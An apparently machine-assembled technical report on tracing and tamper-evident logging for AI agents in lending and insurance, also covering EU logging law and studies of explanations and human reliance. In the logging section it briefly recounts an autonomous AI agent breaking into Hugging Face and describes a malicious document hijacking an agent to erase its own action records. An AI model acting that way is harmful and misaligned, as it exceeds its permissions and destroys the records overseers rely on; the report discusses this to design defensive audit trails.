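Content capture means storing prompts, responses and tool results in a trace, as well as metadata such as times, versions and token counts. OpenTelemetry's conventions make it optional to record the messages sent to the model, the messages it returns, the system prompt and the tool definitions. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. In the insurance trace, span D would hold the customer's account of the damage, and span E might list every claim the customer has made. The next section covers redaction and retention.

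A trace may be incomplete even with content capture switched on, because OpenTelemetry allows tools to offer settings that filter or shorten messages. At about four characters per token, the input to span D has roughly 25,000 characters. If the insurer set a limit of 4,000 characters to save space, the trace would keep about a sixth of the input and might lose the exclusion clause.

Newer interfaces can also leave gaps in a trace. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, in November 2026 the company introduced message threads, which store the conversation on its servers so that each later request contains only the new messages. Anthropic deletes a thread within an hour of its last use. An insurer that logged only its own requests would have to combine several of them to find out what the model had read at a given step.

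Text takes up far more space than metadata. The table is based on assumed sizes of 1.5 kilobytes of metadata per span and four bytes per token. Its second row uses an example from OpenAI's *Tracing*, in which an agent and two helper agents worked for 97 seconds.

| | Spans | Tokens | Metadata only | With content | One year at 10,000 traces a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst-pipe claim | 8 | 13,580 | 12 KB | 66 KB | 44 GB or 242 GB |
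| OpenAI's example | 24 | 252,468 | 36 KB | 1,046 KB | 131 GB or 3.8 TB |

Storing content makes the first trace five or six times as large and the second 29 times as large. Agents use so many tokens partly because each model call usually repeats the conversation so far. In OpenAI's example, 99% of the tokens were input. In the insurance trace, span F's input repeats everything in span D. If the insurer stored each message once and referred to it from both spans, it would keep 7,320 tokens instead of 13,580. Compression would reduce the total further. Even without these savings, ordinary storage for a few terabytes a year is cheap, but commercial monitoring services often charge by the amount of data they receive.

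### Traces from the model provider

A company that rents a model can record what it sends and receives, but not what happens on the provider's servers. Providers have begun to export records of that server activity. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta that sends traces from its hosted agents, main model interface and software libraries to any tool that accepts OpenTelemetry's format. According to Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), the traces cover each agent turn, model call and tool use, with timings, token counts and identifiers, and follow OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions. Customers must enter a destination in Anthropic's console before the hosted agents and model interface export traces, while the libraries export them automatically.

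Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), a blog post that summarises Anthropic's setup guides, compares the two routes. Tracing from Anthropic's servers works with any program that calls the model. It covers tools that run on those servers, such as web search, but not tools that run on the customer's own machines. Tracing from the libraries covers the customer's tools but not the server tools. If a customer uses both, the spans for one request appear in a single trace. Customers who reach the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry can use only the libraries. Server tracing sends only metadata unless an administrator chooses full content. Names can change during the beta, so Anthropic advises customers to pin the library version.

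For the insurance assistant, Anthropic's export could supply the spans for the two model calls and, with the library, for the claim-history lookup. The insurer would still have to write the spans for its own search, where the fault in the burst-pipe claim occurred, and for its rule check and approval program.

Anthropic's Agent SDK has separate tracing, also in beta, which is off by default. Two documented problems matter for an audit. If the store is unreachable or rejects the data, the agent keeps running and the SDK discards the spans, reporting an error only if someone has switched on diagnostics. And by default, each event identifies the company's own account, not the customer or employee the agent acted for, so the company has to add that person's identity to each call.

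Tracing is on by default for OpenAI's hosted agents, and a dashboard shows the recorded inputs and outputs of each step. Organisations with export enabled can download the traces in OpenTelemetry's format, but the download does not set up delivery of later traces. The insurer would need a scheduled job to fetch each session's traces, and the job would have to allow for delays because OpenAI builds a trace only after the turn ends.

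### Why a sample is enough for debugging but not for audit

Busy services often keep only some of their traces. With head sampling, a service chooses whether to keep a trace when the request starts. It commonly treats the random trace identifier as a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the trace if that number is below the sampling rate, for example 0.1. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, applies such a rate to the root span. Later programs read that sampling decision from the flag at the end of the `traceparent` line and follow it, so the store gets either the whole trace or none of it.

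A head sampler can use only the information available at the start. OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that tools should set when they open a model-call span because a sampler may need them: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. An engineer could therefore keep every call to a newly installed model, but not every refusal, because the claim's outcome is still unknown when the sampler decides.

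Tail sampling chooses which traces to keep after their requests seem to be finished. Until then, a collector, a program between the service and the store, holds all the spans of each trace in memory. Its rules might keep every trace that contains an error or lasts more than 30 seconds, and 5% of the rest. This catches many more faults for the same amount of storage, but the collector must receive every span and have enough memory for all unfinished requests. It also has to stop waiting at some point, typically after a set time such as half a minute. In the burst-pipe claim, it would apply its rules 24 minutes before the handler made a decision, so the rules couldn't take that decision into account.

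Sampling suits debugging because a recurring fault gives the engineer many chances to capture an example, and any example will do. At a 10% sampling rate, the chance of having at least one is 41% after five affected claims and 90% after 22.

When an auditor or a customer asks about a particular claim, 10% head sampling leaves a 90% chance that its trace doesn't exist. Tail sampling with the rules above would be even less likely to keep the burst-pipe trace, which had no errors and took less than ten seconds before it reached the handler. No sampling rule can select the claims that people will dispute months later. Tail sampling also distorts simple counts. If 100 of 10,000 claims have errors, the collector keeps those 100 and 495 others, so errors make up 17% of the stored traces but 1% of the claims. An analyst can correct for this only if the collector records the sampling rate with each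 trace.

The insurer can keep detailed traces for only a sample of claims, but it needs to keep a smaller decision record, including the trace identifier, for every claim. Exports can also fail silently, so the insurer should regularly compare the number of claims it decided with the number of records it holds.

### Finding the faulty step

Engineers increasingly use language models to read traces, because a run with dozens of steps takes a person a long time to read. Researchers test the models on failed runs in which someone has already marked the step where the error occurred. Step accuracy is the share of these runs for which a method correctly identifies that step. For the burst-pipe claim, that step would be the retrieval in span C, although the error first becomes visible in the draft from span F.

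In 2025 Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for finding the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, but no method found the step that caused the failure more than 14.2% of the time.

A method can also fail because the log leaves too much out. If the log for the burst-pipe claim held only outputs, it would show a well-argued refusal, but a reader would need the input to see which wording the refusal relied on.

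Metadata can show that a step crashed, stalled or used far more tokens than usual, but not which sentence in a long input misled the model. A team that stores only metadata may therefore learn from a customer's complaint that something went wrong and still be unable to tell where the fault began.

The right metadata can make up for some of the missing text. In the burst-pipe claim, the document version was enough to locate the fault. Before storing all text permanently, a team can check which short attributes would have revealed its past faults.

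A high score on a benchmark of this kind would not prove that a method had used the evidence. If 70 of 200 faults were in the third step, a program that always answered "step 3" would get 35% without reading anything. If researchers had planted the errors, the altered text might also be shorter than the text around it or formatted differently. Researchers can test for such shortcuts by comparing each method with simple rules, such as always choosing the most common position or the longest step. They can also hide the evidence and see whether the score drops, as it should if the method was using it.

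Replay lets the engineer test a suspicion directly. The engineer restores everything up to the suspect step, changes that step and runs the rest again. For the burst-pipe claim, the engineer would replace the 2025 wording in span C with the 2026 wording and repeat the model calls. Because a model's answers vary, the engineer should run both versions several times. If the assistant refuses the claim five times out of five with the old wording and pays it five times out of five with the new one, the search step almost certainly caused the refusal. If it still refuses three times out of five with the new wording, something else probably contributed.

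Replaying a run requires the exact prompts and tool results, so a trace that records only metadata is not enough. The engineer should feed in the recorded results of earlier tool calls instead of calling the tools again, since the claim history may have changed and some tools send letters or move money. The original model version must also still be available, and providers may not guarantee that for long.

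The best method on Who&When named the right step in only about one failure in seven, so an engineer should use a language model's answer as a first place to look and confirm it by replay before changing the pipeline. A team can measure how well a tool works on its own system by planting faults, such as an outdated document, a wrong tool result or a missing rule, at varied steps in test claims and checking the tool's answers against the simple rules above.

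## Keeping decision records that can be reconstructed and trusted

A decision record holds the inputs, versions, settings and output that an engineer would need to reconstruct one past decision. Without one, the company may have overwritten or deleted much of this information by the time a customer complains.

### What a record must hold

| | Loan service | Insurance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Application number, time, trace identifier | Claim number, time, trace identifier |
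| Inputs | Feature values given to the model; the form and credit report behind them | Full text of each model call: system prompt, customer's message, retrieved passages, tool results |
| Versions | Model, calibrator, code that calculates the features, list of reason codes | Model that answered, prompt template, policy wording, search index, tools, rule check |
| Settings | Threshold of 20%; baseline for the attributions | Temperature, length limit, agreement needed for quick approval |
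| Output | Score, probability, decision, reasons sent | Drafts, verdict, amount, cited clause, letter sent |
| Human action | Any override, by whom and why | Handler, version of the draft shown, edits |
| Authority | Credit policy that allows automatic refusals, and who approved it | Account and permissions the assistant used, and for whom it acted |

The decision record has to include the input values the model received, which may differ from those in the customer's file. Suppose an applicant leaves the income box blank and the service fills in the average, $3,500. The lender needs to store the $3,500 so that the score can be recalculated, and the original form so that a reviewer can see the applicant didn't supply that figure. It also needs to record the version of the code that filled in the value.

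The insurance assistant's inputs are harder to collect because they come from several places. The program that runs the assistant combines them just before each model call, and they may never exist together again. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practical guide, recommends saving a copy at that moment. The record then needs only a link to the copy and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Anyone who retrieves the copy later can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. If storage is limited, Darinor suggests hashing everything but copying only what would be hard to recreate, such as search results.

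Standard traces record little about whether an agent's actions were authorised. OpenTelemetry's conventions define fields for an agent's identifier and version. But TinyFish, an AI agent company, points out that they have none for who authorised the agent, whether a policy permitted a tool call, or who approved the call. This matters most when an assistant works under an employee's login. If it looks up a claim history through a claims handler's account, the database will record that the handler looked it up. Darinor recommends storing each action with the assistant's own identity and the permission it used.

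### Linking a decision to its sources

Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and which steps used or changed it. In 2013 the web standards body W3C published PROV, a standard model for provenance. PROV has three kinds of item: entities, such as data, documents and model versions; activities, such as one run of the scoring program; and agents, meaning any person, organisation or software responsible for what happened. The term "agent" is therefore much broader in PROV than in "language-model agent".

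Named relations connect these items. For a loan refusal on 10 November 2025, they might include:

| PROV relation | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| `wasGeneratedBy` | Refusal | Scoring run |
| `used` | Scoring run | Feature values, model version 12, threshold of 20% |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | Count of missed payments | Credit report fetched that day |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | Scoring run | Loan service |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | Loan service | Credit department |

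An auditor can follow the links from the refusal back to the credit report. An engineer can also follow links forward, from a document to the drafts that used it. If the insurance assistant used an outdated policy wording for the burst-pipe claim, the engineer can list every other claim whose draft used the same document. Some of those drafts may not have depended on it, because `used` shows only that the document was among the inputs.

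The lender can't replace stored inputs with a fresh lookup. Suppose the refused applicant had three missed payments, a debt ratio of 45% and an income of $3,500, and the lender used the scorecard from section 4. By the time the applicant complains six months later, the credit bureau has deleted one of the missed payments because it was someone else's, another has dropped out of the twelve-month window, and the applicant has had a pay rise.

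| Source of the data | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Income | Score | Default risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision record | 3 | 45% | $3,500 | −1.1 | 25% |
| Lookup of today's data | 1 | 40.4% | $3,900 | −1.6 | 17% |
| Lookup today of the position on 10 November 2025 | 2 | 45% | $3,500 | −1.6 | 17% |

Both lookups give a risk below the 20% threshold, so the lender would wrongly conclude that its service had miscalculated. The service had calculated correctly from a credit report that was wrong. Even searching for the data as of the refusal date fails, because the bureau's database now contains the corrected history. Some databases solve this by storing both the date each fact became true and the date the database received it. An auditor can then find out what the lender believed on the day of the refusal.

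The insurer has the same problem with documents. After engineers add a date filter to the search step, the old query returns the correct wording and no longer reproduces the fault in the burst-pipe claim.

### Why a second run may give another answer

A lender that keeps the original inputs, model and software can rerun a loan decision. A tree ensemble adds up the same numbers each time, so the new score should match the old one, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A language model may produce different text from the same input.

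The same prompt can produce different answers partly by design, because the model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Engineers can switch this off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable token, but answers still vary in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces most of the remaining variation to the way servers handle many requests at once.

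Computers round the results of additions, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down both times, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Servers process requests in batches to save time, and their software may divide up long sums differently for large and small batches. The rounding errors in one customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. These errors are usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

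Thinking Machines found that repeating one large matrix multiplication on a graphics processor 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time, but changing the batch size changed the result. Many engineers had blamed inconsistent outputs on parallel processing, since processors working side by side can finish parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found that this normally doesn't happen when language models generate text.

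To see how much this affects real answers, the researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". A one-word verdict on a claim should vary less than a 1,000-token essay, but it could still change if the model assigned nearly equal probability to two verdicts.

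The researchers then rewrote the three operations that involve long sums, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. They measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one graphics processor. A set of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. Improving one of the operations reduced that to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines had not tried hard to make it fast, so more work could reduce the slowdown. Identical answers also require the same hardware and software versions, which a company would have to preserve for as long as it wanted to repeat old runs.

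An insurer that rents a model can't make these changes to the provider's servers. The provider may also update the software around the model or retire the model. For example, OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, about thirteen months after releasing it. Customers can no longer rerun decisions that depended on it, however good their records are.

A company should therefore store every output it acts on. At five applications per second and 2 kilobytes per record, the loan service needs only about 315 gigabytes a year. The lender can still rerun a random sample of recent decisions every night and compare the scores. A mismatch suggests that the record is missing something, such as a library version, and the engineers can fix it while they still remember what changed.

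Rerunning a disputed claim twenty times can show how often the insurance assistant would refuse it, but only the stored draft shows what the assistant wrote at the time. The best results to leave for later recomputation are exact ones that few people will ask for, such as TreeSHAP attributions for approved applicants, provided the lender has kept the model, the software and any baseline rows.

### Showing that nobody has changed the log

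An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the records since the company wrote them. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including the previous record's hash in the calculation of each new one:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is record $i$ and $H$ is the hash function. In a simple example, each record is a default risk in per cent, and the hash is the last three digits of 37 times the previous hash plus the record. The chain starts from 500.

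| Record | Default risk | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 37 × 500 + 25 = 18,525 | 525 |
| 2 | 18 | 37 × 525 + 18 = 19,443 | 443 |
| 3 | 31 | 37 × 443 + 31 = 16,422 | 422 |

Suppose the lender mistakenly refused the second applicant, whose 18% is below the threshold, and an employee changes the record to 22% to hide the mistake. Recalculating the second hash now gives 447, which doesn't match the stored 443. If the employee replaces that hash as well, the third one should be 570, but the log still has 422. An employee who can write to the whole file can replace that too, making the chain consistent again. Only someone who noted the final hash, 422, before the change could then detect it.

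The simple hash function above would be useless in practice, because a record of 1,018 gives the same hash as a record of 18. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which no published method can find two inputs with the same hash.

Brian Kuan's open-source package for AI agents, Halo-record, keeps a chain of this kind. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, reports that a chain the operator holds can show that nobody has altered or reordered the records, but not that the log is complete, because the operator could delete a day's records and recalculate the chain. However, recalculating the chain would hide alterations just as easily. Both problems call for a witness outside the operator's control who regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the witness does this once an hour, the operator can still rewrite up to an hour of records without detection. Kuan plans to fund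 the project by selling a witness service, and says that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one record without seeing the others. For four records, the program hashes each one, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two new hashes into one, called the root. To show that record 3 belongs to the log, the lender hands over that record, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with the one the witness holds. For a log of a million records, this takes 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. With a simple chain, the auditor would have to work through every record after the disputed one.

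An outside timestamping service can prove that records existed by a certain time. The lender sends it the latest hash or root, and the service returns a signed statement containing the hash and the time, without seeing the records. The timestamp doesn't prove that the records were written on the dates they carry. If a record dated 10 November first appears under a timestamp from 20 November, the lender could have written it at any point before the 20th. Signature methods can also become breakable over time, so records that have to last for decades need new timestamps periodically.

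None of these techniques can reveal an event that the service never recorded. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took about 17,600 actions over five days. According to Kuan, Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Hashes can't correct a false record either. If the approval program writes "approved by handler" when no handler has looked at the draft, the hash chain will preserve the false entry unchanged.

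Comparing the log with records from other systems can help reveal missing and false entries. A refusal letter with no matching decision record points to a missing entry, and an approval logged when the handler wasn't logged in points to a false one. Darinor recommends that the program around the model record each action, using a login that can add entries but not read, change or delete them. The agent should have no tool that can reach the same storage. Then a malicious document that takes control of the agent can't make it erase the record of its earlier actions.

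### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems. Three articles contain the main duties:

| Article | Who it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Build in automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | Monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

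A lender that builds and uses its own model has both sets of duties. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives six months as the minimum period for keeping logs. The period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers that are banks or other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the documentation that law requires. Six months is probably too short for loans, because a lender may wait a year or more to learn who defaulted. Regulation B already requires US lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months.

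The Act leaves most of the content of the logs open. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the logs to record events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after its release, and let deployers check how it is working. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

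Engineers therefore have to interpret the article for other systems. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* matches it to familiar tools, such as a log of every prediction, dataset version numbers and an identifier for each training run. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and tool calls do not satisfy the article when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The article's wording doesn't settle this, since it mentions human reviewers only for biometric systems. But a lender has good reason to log its loan officers' overrides, because it would be hard to monitor a loan model without them.

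The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties without changing the three articles. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems in products covered by Annex I, such as safety components. The exemption for older systems described in section 5 also applies, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Home insurance claims fall outside Annex III, so the insurer would keep its records for other reasons, such as complaints and lawsuits.

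Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard (one listed in the EU's Official Journal), regulators presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act. As of October 2026, there was no such standard for logging. The closest was the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC that went out for comment in May. It covers how to choose which events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and how its clauses relate to the Act.

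The European draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international text had just reached its final draft, and StandICT.eu's undated listing, *Artificial intelligence*, shows the same status. The October update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) counted one published harmonised standard and described the rest as still under development. The published standard covers quality management and took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A lender designing its log now can use the drafts as a checklist but should expect to revise the log later.

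### Personal data in the records

A full record of an insurance claim may contain the customer's address, finances and health, as well as remarks about relatives or neighbours. Under the GDPR, a company may keep no more personal data than it needs, for no longer than it needs it. People can also ask a company to delete their data, with some exceptions, such as when another law requires the company to keep it. These rules seem at first to conflict with keeping a log designed to reveal deletions.

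Redaction only partly solves the problem. Halo-record, for example, looks for common formats of secrets and personal data, and stores only hashes and redacted summaries of the values. A search for formats will find an email address but will probably miss a sentence such as "my son's asthma has got worse since the leak". Redaction can also remove evidence. If software had blanked out every date in the burst-pipe claim, nobody could have seen that the policy wording came from the wrong year.

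Replacing personal data with a hash doesn't reliably hide it, because someone can hash every possible value and look for a match. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer can do this almost instantly. Mixing a long, secret random number into each hash prevents this. But nobody can reconstruct a decision from a hash alone, so the insurer still has to keep the original text somewhere.

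The insurer can delete a customer's text without breaking the hash chain by splitting the record. The log holds identifiers, versions and hashes, while a separate store holds the full text, encrypted with a different key for each customer. Engineers work with a redacted copy. To delete a customer's text, the insurer destroys that customer's key and any backups of it. Nobody can then read the stored text, but the chain can still be verified because the insurer calculated its hashes from the encrypted version. The insurer also has to find any readable copies elsewhere, such as in a commercial monitoring tool. The identifiers left in the log may still be personal data. If the insurer starts a new chain every month, it can eventually delete old months in full without breaking the later ones.

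An engineer can usually find a fault from metadata and redacted text, but an auditor needs the full text of particular claims. The store can require a claim number and a reason before it decrypts anything. It should also log every time someone reads a record, and the people with access to the text should not be able to edit that log.

The model provider may also keep a copy. Darinor gives OpenAI's default retention period for its API as 30 days, or none for customers with zero-retention terms. Most complaints arrive after 30 days, so the insurer can't rely on the provider's copy as evidence. But while that copy exists, deleting the insurer's own records doesn't remove the customer's data from the provider's servers.

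Courts can override these retention periods. In May 2025, in a copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers had brought against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect its ChatGPT Enterprise customers or customers with zero-retention terms. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September, but in November the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. A court could make similar demands of an insurer. Once the insurer expects a lawsuit, it may have to stop deleting relevant records or destroying the keys to them.

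## Whether explanations and confidence scores improve people's decisions

A claims handler may see a confidence score, cited clauses and a written explanation beside a draft. To find out whether the explanation helps, researchers have to compare the handler's decisions with those made by the handler alone, by the AI alone, and by the handler with the AI's answer but no explanation. Leaving out one of these comparisons can make an explanation look more useful than it is. In an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI and its explanations, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked at eight earlier studies of this kind in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found none in which people with explanations beat the AI alone.

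Over-reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures reliance by asking people to decide before and after they see the advice:

| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance |
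| Wrong | Right | Kept | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct reliance on the AI |

If a person's first decision, made before seeing the AI's advice, already matches that advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. Many experiments skip the first decision and only count how often people agree with the AI's wrong answers.

### Three experiments with conventional models

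Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 crowd workers to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Some workers also saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. These workers switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, as they should, but their final decisions were no more accurate than those of workers who saw no score.

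In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the score with a bar chart of Shapley values. People switched about as often when the model was unsure as when it was sure, and their accuracy did not improve either. But only nine people saw the charts, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

In a much larger test, Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions from a law school entrance test, and kept about 100 for each version of the experiment. They picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its calibrated confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw the most influential words highlighted reached 88%.

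No type of explanation helped people significantly more than the confidence score did in any of the three tasks, even when a person had written the explanation or chosen the highlights. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. For book reviews, however, most people could spot the AI's mistakes unaided, and highlights did not mislead them.

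Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested readable models instead of separate explanations. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Only some could see its formula, but the predictions were the same either way. People who saw a two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who had an eight-feature model with a hidden formula.

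In one experiment, a formula for estimating apartment prices added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note about the layout, the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected such errors better in another experiment, where they estimated every price before seeing the model. A readable credit scorecard may therefore not help a loan officer notice an applicant it has scored wrongly, though it still lets an auditor check the model.

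### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations so that they could compare different tasks. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to this shortfall.

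Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In one set of experiments on classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In the same researchers' experiments on fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI.

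Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared people who saw an AI's answer and an explanation with people who saw only the answer. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between these types were not significant.

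Explanations could help under some conditions even if their average effect is near zero. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed Vaccaro's data to compare experiments that did and didn't tell participants the right answer after each case. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, people working with the AI did worse, by 0.31, than the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range includes zero.

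Feedback may help people learn when an AI is reliable, but only 10 of the 74 papers included it and none varied it experimentally. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants got feedback after every case and outperformed both the AI and people working alone. But they did just as well with only a confidence score, so this result is not enough to recommend explanations.

Medical studies look more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reports that 23 of 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions found an improvement and four found no change. But most of these studies compared clinicians before and after they received AI help, so the improvement may have come from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of a wider range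 of studies, found that wrong advice substantially lowered clinicians' performance and that clinicians often could not tell wrong advice from right. Explanations often raised trust in good systems and lowered it in poor ones, but sometimes made clinicians accept more wrong recommendations.

### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose rather than a bar chart. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual yes-or-no style questions with help from a model that was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, and varied whether the model's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column averages the two before it.

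| Shown with the answer | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but adding an explanation to them undid most of the benefit when the model was wrong. The best display therefore depends on the model's accuracy. If the model were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would be right 74% of the time with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. They would be right 90% of the time if they accepted every answer.

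The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of a language model's citations. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, though the people who checked may have been more careful anyway. Participants also did better when a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself, answering correctly 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent.

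People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues (2026) had non-experts judge an AI's verdicts on factual claims and let them inspect the underlying evidence. Participants consulted the evidence less often when they also had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient.

Other recent experiments found little or no gain in accuracy from explanations that language models wrote:

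- In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with the help of a model's written analysis. Showing the analysis all at once or piece by piece did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.
- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy was 37.0% without help, 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw its explanation, while their confidence rose. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants.
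- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came on cases where it was wrong. Accuracy hardly changed.

Evidence on expressions of uncertainty is somewhat better. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites two laboratory studies: in one, uncertainty cues reduced over-reliance, and in the other, highlighting the model's confidence helped people catch errors. It also cites a third in which marking uncertain words reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down, and did not reliably help them judge when to rely on the model. A handler who becomes suspicious of every draft will accept fewer wrong drafts but also reject more correct ones.

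### Why explanations fail, and when they have helped

Many people take it as a sign that an answer is sound if it comes with an explanation. In the 2025 experiment with sources, some participants wrote that they had rejected answers because they had no explanation, though a missing explanation does not show whether an answer is right. Psychologists have found that people accept explanations with little or irrelevant content, especially when short of time or knowledge.

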